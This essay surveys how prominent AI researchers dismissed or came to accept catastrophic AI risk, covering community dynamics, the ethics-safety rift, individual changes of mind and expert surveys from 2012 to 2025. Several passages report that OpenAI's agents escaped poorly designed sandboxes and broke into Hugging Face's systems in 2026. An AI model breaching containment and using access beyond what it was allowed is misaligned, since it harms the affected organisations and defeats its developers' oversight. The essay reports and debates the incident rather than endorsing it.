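Careful researchers had some good reasons to be wary of the community and some bad ones. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first answer is the most worrying, because people who only want to talk to their colleagues are unlikely to hear the best objections to their work.

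*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the AI safety community produced and spread its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the same network, and then work at a technology company while reading research on the network's forums. Ahmed told Overthink that a strong sense of urgency led people to build very quickly on forum posts that had not been peer reviewed. The community's growth was therefore weaker evidence for its beliefs than it seemed, because many members had learned the same arguments from the same few books.

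Money made this worse. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, but they made it hard for an outsider to treat its views and OpenAI's as independent. In December 2021 two researchers on existential risk published a critique of their own field's methods and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. The disagreements were partly about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Researchers who expect criticism to endanger a grant have an incentive to agree, whether or not the funder would actually withdraw it.

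Mistakes were also hard to catch. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* points out that some dangers may appear only in the future, so funders get little useful feedback on whether their strategies work.

Peer review would not have solved all these problems. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that reviewing in computer science is often slow and careless, and that machine learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review. They also read each other's papers on social media. Above all, the safety community lacked criticism from people who did not share its assumptions.

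These are reasons to give little weight to the number of people on LessWrong who believed in the risk, but anyone who used them to ignore the argument was using them as a pretext. The argument was older than Yudkowsky, and a version of it was in the field's standard textbook.

### AI ethics against AI safety

By the early 2020s, some of the fiercest criticism came from other people who worried about AI. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while those in AI safety concentrate on the loss of control over more capable systems. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that a few months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise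 each other". He compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's Life of Brian.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks Aaronson made the hostility sound too symmetrical. Häggström expected each side to be telling the other to stop taking up attention, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He says his own sympathies are mainly with safety. The imbalance may also arise because people who think they are losing a competition for money and attention have more reason to complain.

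Ethics researchers thought they were losing. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, they resented safety advocates who called their concerns dumb or less serious than extinction. Some had lost their jobs for speaking up about present harms, often at companies that later invested heavily in alignment. Safety researchers disputed that they had more resources and objected when critics called their worries a fetish or a religion without addressing them.

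Some critics went further and traced the whole concern about alignment to racism or eugenics. They also used the acronym TESCREAL, which combines transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the distant future) and four other movements. The movements overlap in members and history, so the term can be useful to historians. But when critics use it to answer an argument, it is stigma by association, because it lets them hold someone who is worried about AI responsible for the views of all seven movements.

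Some of the friction came from bad manners, or what looked like bad manners. Safety researchers sometimes went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. This may have been normal among rationalists, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.

AI ethics and AI safety have more in common than their quarrels suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that poorly researched attacks put off newcomers and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views.

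### From cranks to a lobby

After 2022, critics still called these communities strange but complained more about their money and influence. Early that year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist, began funding AI safety and related causes on a large scale through the FTX Future Fund. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November and the fund dissolved. A jury convicted him of seven charges a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* connects the fraud to the movement's advice to earn a lot of money and give it away, which it describes as vulnerable to the idea that the ends justify the means. The fraud gave people who already distrusted effective altruists a much better reason to do so, although it had no bearing on whether AI was dangerous.

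In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement for his removal, although the board had not given safety as its reason.

The dispute then moved into national politics. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, whose founders included Amodei and others with ties to effective altruism, of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Activists faced a different problem when someone motivated by "doomer" ideas carried out an attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and people in the AI safety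 community unequivocally condemned the attack, while some opponents of AI with no connection to that community celebrated it.

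## 2020 to 2026: how dismissal stopped being the default

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio began warning publicly about existential risk in the spring of 2023, but LeCun never did. By the time critics were complaining about the influence of people who feared AI, those people included Hinton and Bengio.

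### The order of events

In mid-2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word in a text). Given a few examples, it could translate, answer questions or write simple code without separate training for each task. It impressed many researchers, but Hinton and Bengio changed their minds only after seeing its successors.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its letter, signed by Bengio, calling for a six-month pause on the largest experiments. Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did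 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Stuart Russell had been giving similar warnings since the 1990s, and his audience certainly grew after ChatGPT arrived. According to Air Mail, hardly anyone listened before then, and afterwards everyone from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping was hearing them. That account understates the attention he received in the 2010s, when he had a well-funded centre at Berkeley.

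By the end of 2025, some critics thought machine learning researchers had become too preoccupied with catastrophe, a criticism few people would have thought necessary ten years earlier. At that year's NeurIPS, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that a journalist objected to Bengio talking about AIs deceiving their creators some years from now without mentioning the fake videos already affecting public debate.

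The argument over AI risk intensified in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, including one in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check this. If he was right, people inside the laboratories were still understating their worries in 2026, even though the subject had become respectable.

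Two days later, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of its most advanced capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic and the right to publish their findings, and that his rivals agreed about slowing down. By the end of the following week, nobody had slowed down.

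OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who backed a slowdown. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, lists the slowdown's opponents as the US president, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and the Chinese authorities. In 2015 the press had contrasted worried outsiders with calm "genuine A.I. researchers". By 2026 several of the people building the most capable systems were worried, and some of the most powerful people reassuring the public came from outside the field.

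### Bengio's account of looking away

In August 2023 Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that before that year he had believed the usual arguments against taking the risk seriously. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries" away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance.

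He had read Russell's *Human Compatible*, which made the opposing case, before it was published in 2019. He understood its argument "intellectually" but did not absorb what it meant for his own career. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and he went on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio's views changed gradually after ChatGPT's release. TIME describes his first reaction as "visceral", but by his own account he began by looking for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to deep learning. He was struck that its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and more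 or better data. He had previously published arguments that such systems lacked essential ingredients, but he now revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

The new evidence Bengio cites is about timing. He seems to have done much of his reading about AI safety after he changed his estimate. He concluded from it that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which had been just as true in 2019.

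Bengio also writes that researchers want to believe their work is good for the world, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments". He had spent his career since 1986 on this research, and it was painful to think that it might do great harm. (A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying that.) His account is unusually candid, and it is more convincing because he admits that biases probably still affect his thinking. But people who change their minds often judge their former selves harshly, and Bengio had publicly taken Russell's argument seriously in the 2019 Facebook debate.

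His essay does not mention the concern about "fear-mongering" that he described to *Popular Science* in 2015. That concern was about the field's reputation, though he did not say it affected his view of the risk.

### Hinton's timelines

Hinton's earlier opinion is on record in a November 2015 *New Yorker* article, which describes a conversation he had with Nick Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was already gloomy about controlling it, and said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

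When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His account of his earlier view matches what he had said in 2015. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%.

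Hinton had therefore accepted the less comforting half of the argument for years, and had been able to carry on because he thought the date was distant. His new evidence was partly the performance of the latest models and partly an argument about hardware, which Bengio summarises. Many copies of a digital system can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned almost exactly. People have to share what they learn through language, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. If machines ever learn from experience as well as people do, this advantage should take them further. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would stop at the human level, but it is little help in predicting how soon AI would get there.

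He also said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. His obligations to his employer had constrained what he said in public, and he did not attribute that constraint to a fear of ridicule.

### Carlini's essay to his earlier self

Nicholas Carlini is a computer scientist who specialises in attacking machine learning systems to find their weaknesses. In March 2025, during a free week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, he wrote about 10,000 words meant to persuade the person he had been five years earlier. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says that in 2019 he first encountered a serious version of the idea that advanced models could lead to bad outcomes, when Google sent him to a dinner OpenAI was holding in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2. He went because he believed the model posed no serious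 risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable.

By then *Superintelligence* had been in print for five years, and Carlini specialised in how machine learning goes wrong. Of the three, he comes closest to saying he had never looked into the question, and he had made up his mind before he arrived at the dinner.

He thinks he was correct about GPT-2, which he says harmed no one, but "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people he argued against were worried about what later models might do. He cites the growth in capability since then as his new evidence. He doesn't mention finding comfort in his old view or fearing for his reputation, though he writes that he had not spoken publicly about these concerns before.

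His present position is also milder than Hinton's. He worries most about things like automated fraud, mass surveillance and unemployment, and considers human extinction less likely than any of them. He reasons that killing everybody would take a more capable machine than running a very good fraud, so the lesser harms would probably come first, and rules made in response to them could then be extended. He concedes that this "falls apart" if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, which he thinks unlikely, because nobody would have time to react to the earlier harms.

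Carlini also noticed that, because talk of extinction sounded like science fiction, many "entirely reasonable researchers" dismissed even the nearer dangers that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

None of the three says he dismissed or neglected the risk because he feared for his reputation. But Hinton and Bengio were too eminent to have much to fear, and few people would volunteer such a motive. All three changed their minds after AI systems improved, and none says that a better version of the philosophical argument persuaded him.

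### LeCun: preventable accidents

LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on bad engineering and considered such incidents "totally preventable". OpenAI had meant to confine its agents to sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but LeCun said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

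This is probably true of the break-in, but it fits badly with his 2019 joke about clever engineers who leave out the safeguards. He was now describing a leading laboratory that had built very capable agents and confined them badly, and he thought many laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If people fail to prevent an easily avoidable accident, there is little reason to be reassured about the harder cases.

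He also offered the defence that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which implies that they had no will of their own. But Russell's coffee robot was dangerous because it did exactly what its designers asked.

LeCun has other reasons for his confidence. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued at an event in Seoul on 12 October that AI advances gradually and in many areas, so a machine able to dominate humanity cannot suddenly appear. He also said that, outside mathematics and software, current systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta for a start-up, AMI Labs, to build "world models", which are meant to understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next.

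If Yann LeCun is right about language models, human-level AI may be further off than Hinton and Bengio think. But in 2019, one of his best reasons for not worrying was that nobody yet had a design for an autonomous machine. He now runs a company that is trying to produce one, and if it succeeds, that reason will no longer apply.

### Ng, Huang and Jordan: suspicion of motives

Andrew Ng still dismisses extinction risk, but he no longer relies much on his comparison to overpopulation on Mars. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. He had made the same accusation to a US Senate forum in December 2023, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). He also told the forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction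 was roughly one in 10 million over a century.

If the risk is one in 10 million, as Ng estimated, his lack of interest in it is perfectly reasonable. But an estimate that low requires extraordinary confidence. The bottom of Hinton's range, 10%, is a million times higher. If Ng allowed one chance in a thousand that Hinton's 10% was correct, that possibility alone would contribute 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a thousand times Ng's whole estimate. Ng could fairly answer that nobody measured Hinton's 10% either, and that people aren't obliged to give weight to every frightening figure somebody proposes. Still, in 2015 he wrote that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come, and it is hard to see how someone that uncertain about the technology could be 99.99999% sure about its consequences.

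Ng has also tried to explain why knowledgeable people give these warnings. In a letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he pointed to incentives, such as that companies training large models want to burden their competitors with regulation. In his October letter in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), he acknowledged that AI's power had created "real problems to solve", but still called fear-mongering a long-standing way to influence investors and politicians.

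Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed about the motives. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as giving doomsday "a 0% chance". Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his commercial interests should discount Huang's reassurance too.

Alexander replies that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. The record is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the worry to sell a product. But his company may now benefit from the worry, and people can sincerely favour rules that suit them.

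Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and one of the founders of modern machine learning, is harder to suspect of having a stake in the outcome. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper *Libération* that October, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He did not mind people discussing it, but thought it very harmful for it to be "the dominant discourse". In 2015 a sceptic could speak for the dominant view, so his complaint shows how far the default had moved.

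Jordan also disputed Hinton's argument about digital copies. He took Hinton to believe that scientists have worked out how the brain functions, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then combine what all the copies learn into a superintelligence, and he found none of these steps credible. Jordan is surely right that nobody fully understands the brain. But the argument as Bengio presents it requires only that machines learn well by some method and share the results quickly, and companies already copy and combine digital models, which nobody can do with brains.

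Jordan also objected to the people raising the alarm. He said Hinton had never created a company that offered real services to real people, and described the young people among them as naive and often not really engineers. But Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Magazines used to dismiss Musk and Hawking because they didn't build AI. Using a similar test on Hinton is much stranger, because his work made the present systems possible.

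### Fast progress without a sudden transformation

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold the sceptical position that has adapted best to recent progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, all three expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research.

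They doubt that capability alone decides how quickly the world changes. An AI may propose a drug in an afternoon, for example, but the clinical trials still take years. They think AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics both ignore such bottlenecks.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. If that persists, AI will be slower to improve itself than its test scores suggest. But they present these as first results and plan to repeat the experiment with better models.

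Kapoor and colleagues' argument about bottlenecks is much stronger for benefits than for harms. A drug company has to wait for regulators, but OpenAI's agents did not need anyone's approval to break into Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this by arguing that society should become more resilient, with alignment as only one of many defences. They are therefore poor examples of dismissal in the sense used here. They doubt that superintelligence will overwhelm every institution, but they have founded a research organisation partly to prepare for what AI may do.

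### The timing premise in 2026

In the 2010s, the most common reason for dismissing the risk was that AGI was very far off, perhaps centuries away. In 2015, even Bart Selman suspected that fundamental barriers would keep computers from becoming great mathematicians.

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Whatever barriers Selman had in mind were not fundamental in mathematics.

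This does not mean that AGI has arrived. The rejected research papers suggest that AI still can't do some of the intellectual work that good researchers do, and LeCun is right that it understands the physical world poorly. Some of the decade's cautious forecasts may still turn out to be correct, such as the White House's 20-year forecast, which runs until 2036. But after eleven years of progress like this, nobody can reasonably assume that AGI is still centuries away.

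Ng's observation that programs learn much less efficiently than people has held up better than his forecast. Language models still learn from vastly more text than any person reads, but they became very capable because companies could supply the text and the computing power. Ng had wrongly assumed that programs would have to learn as efficiently as people before they could become this capable.

Researchers had much less time to prepare than the sceptics assumed, and this error matters most for the claim that safety work was useless in the 2010s. Bengio found in 2023 that nobody knew how to control the agents that companies were racing to build. The sceptics had a point about preparing for unknown designs, because the 2015 debate was mostly about machines that maximise a fixed objective, and hardly anyone was discussing chatbots.

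Faster progress is much weaker evidence that AGI would be dangerous than that it would arrive soon. A machine's ability to prove a theorem has no bearing on whether it would resist being switched off, and LeCun could have been wrong about every date and still be right that engineers will fix the problems as they appear. The break-in at Hugging Face is more relevant to the danger, because it shows that capable agents can do serious things their developers did not intend. It also shows that people could discover the failure, survive it and argue about its causes afterwards.

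## What researchers answered in surveys, 2012 to 2025

Reporters who wrote that AI researchers were not worried usually relied on a handful of interviews. Anonymous surveys are better evidence about a whole field because they reach people journalists would not think to call, and because respondents have less reason to protect their reputations.

Few people surveyed researchers about the future of AI before 2012. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites two early polls. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One of his questions was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, but most of the rest called it "substantial". In 2006, 123 participants at a Dartmouth College conference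 on the next fifty years of AI voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "never" and 41% chose more than fifty years.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a weaker definition than later surveys used. They asked when HLMI would exist and how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. The worst of the five possible answers to the second question was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

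| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

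People usually quoted the bottom row, but it is weak evidence of what mainstream AI researchers thought, because two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors are a better guide. They expected HLMI only ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts did, but thought a catastrophe was a third as likely. On average, they gave a 60% chance to a good or extremely good outcome and a 21% chance to a bad or extremely bad one.

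Even an average of 8% is far from "no cause for concern", though a few very pessimistic respondents could have raised it. Allan Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the top authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes combined. That figure is less sensitive to outliers, but only 29 of the top authors replied.

The other 71 may have thought differently. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to answer such a "biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To find out whether he was typical, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups, pressed them by personal email, and got three more replies. The two from top authors gave earlier dates than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom took some cautious comfort from this, but the other 25 still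 did not answer, so their views are unknown.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

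Etzioni published these figures that September in "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", the article that also contained the insult to Bostrom.

Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about whether AI was a threat. He had described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted everyone who chose a later date as unworried. Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. He and Dafoe wrote that the same reasoning would permit people to ignore climate change. They added that Bostrom's own respondents would have chosen the same answer, since more than half of them gave dates over 25 years away for even a 50% chance of human-level AI.

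Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and it is a serious fault in Etzioni's article. But they went too far in calling the two sets of results entirely consistent. A quarter of the fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, which may explain some of the gap. But someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive can hardly think it a threat, so a quarter of the fellows did support Etzioni's headline. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that he could have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That is no fairer, because the survey had no option for fellows who didn't know.

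In his reply of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for the insult and welcomed further agreement that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, which he said his article had provided, and that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure a threat. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

### The 2016 survey of conference authors

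*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey that best fits mainstream machine learning as defined here. In May and June 2016, Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML in 2015, 1,634 people in all. They offered payment, promised confidentiality and did not mention the survey's content in the invitation. They received 352 replies (21%). To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so many results rest on far fewer than 352 answers.

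One question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist some day and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". (These add up to only 80%, because each is the middle answer for its own outcome.)

At least half of the respondents put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more. They answered four months before Etzioni's article.

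Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents a short version of Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, which ends with the warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The first three rows of the table give their reactions. The fourth gives answers to a separate question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it already did.

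| Question | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Important: 34% | Among the most important: 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
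| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |
| What priority should society give to research on AI safety? | Far lower: 5% | Lower: 6% | Unchanged: 41% | Higher: 35% | Far higher: 12% |

About 70% thought that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. Only 36% thought it at least as valuable to work on now as other problems in AI, while 63% thought it less valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% (70 + 63 − 100) must have thought the problem important but less valuable to work on now than others.

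Andrew Ng told Fusion in 2015 that working on the problem was not productive "right now", and a large part of his field held a similar view. He also called the danger a phantom, but only 11% of respondents said that the problem was not real.

In the last row, nearly half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and only 11% wanted a lower one. But Grace and colleagues defined such research broadly. Their examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, as well as research on existential risk. Someone could have asked for a higher priority with only interpretability in mind. Also, only 167 people answered the question.

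Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex in 2017, was pleased but puzzled by the results. He disclosed that Katja Grace, the lead author, was his girlfriend. He estimated that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's problem. He multiplied these figures to estimate that 14% believed all three, yet only 5% ranked the problem among the field's most important. He wondered whether the rest had accepted the argument without acting on it, as people do when they agree that they should give far more to charity but don't.

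The multiplication is valid only if the three opinions are unrelated, which Alexander admitted he could not check. Another, less psychological explanation is that a researcher may think a problem is real and might arrive soon, but still see nothing useful to do about it with the systems of 2016.

### How the wording changed the forecasts

The headline forecast, which averaged the individual estimates, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name a number of years for each probability, and the simple medians of their answers were 15 and 40 years. They gave other respondents a number of years and asked for a probability. Logically, the two formats should produce the same forecast, but the second group's median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30% rather than 50%.

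Asking about jobs had a larger effect. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), some respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before estimating when machines could do every occupation. Their median for a 50% chance of full automation was 90 years, more than twice the median for HLMI. The gap was wider still among respondents who gave probabilities. They put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 10%, but the chance of fully automating labour by then at 0.01%. These answers seem inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job.

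Answers also varied a great deal by region. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74, based on the combined individual forecasts. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

Respondents' opinions were not firm, since they changed so much with the wording of the questions. The White House cited a consensus that general AI was at least decades away, which was roughly right about the middle of the distribution, but respondents hardly agreed with one another. Alexander noted that several were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

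### Whether opinion moved

Other researchers repeated the question about outcomes in 2019, and Grace's group did so in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) reports the results of all four surveys. The years in the last column come from the combined forecasts, so the figure for 2016 differs slightly from the 40-year median above.

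| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Median chance of "extremely good" | Want more safety research | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 20% | 48% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% | 20% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 10% | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 10% | 70% | 2047 |

Public discussion of AI risk changed greatly between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, but researchers' median estimate of the probability of the worst outcome stayed the same. The average estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

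The median was also the same as in 2016, when a magazine could still describe people worried about AI as knowing nothing about it. Whatever changed in public, researchers as a group did not suddenly go from privately thinking the danger was close to zero to thinking it was substantial.

The surveys reached different people each time, from a field that was growing very fast, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, though those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 paper, led the 2019 survey with a different team. The dip to 2% that year may reflect a real change, a difference in who replied, or chance.

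Other opinions did change. In 2016, 39% of respondents called Russell's problem important or among the most important in the field. In 2023, 54% chose the top two answers. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from a third to 57%. Support for more safety research rose by about 20 percentage points, nearly all of it before ChatGPT's release. But in 2023 respondents still did not generally think that Russell's problem was currently more valuable to work on than other problems.

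In 2023, 68% of respondents thought a good outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely than a bad one. Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress while 35% chose slower. Of eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, worried the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The typical respondent was optimistic, yet also saw a small but far from negligible chance of extinction.

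Grace's group ran the survey again in 2024. The results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts published its *FAQ* on the methods at the end of October 2025.

### Who answered, and what 5% means

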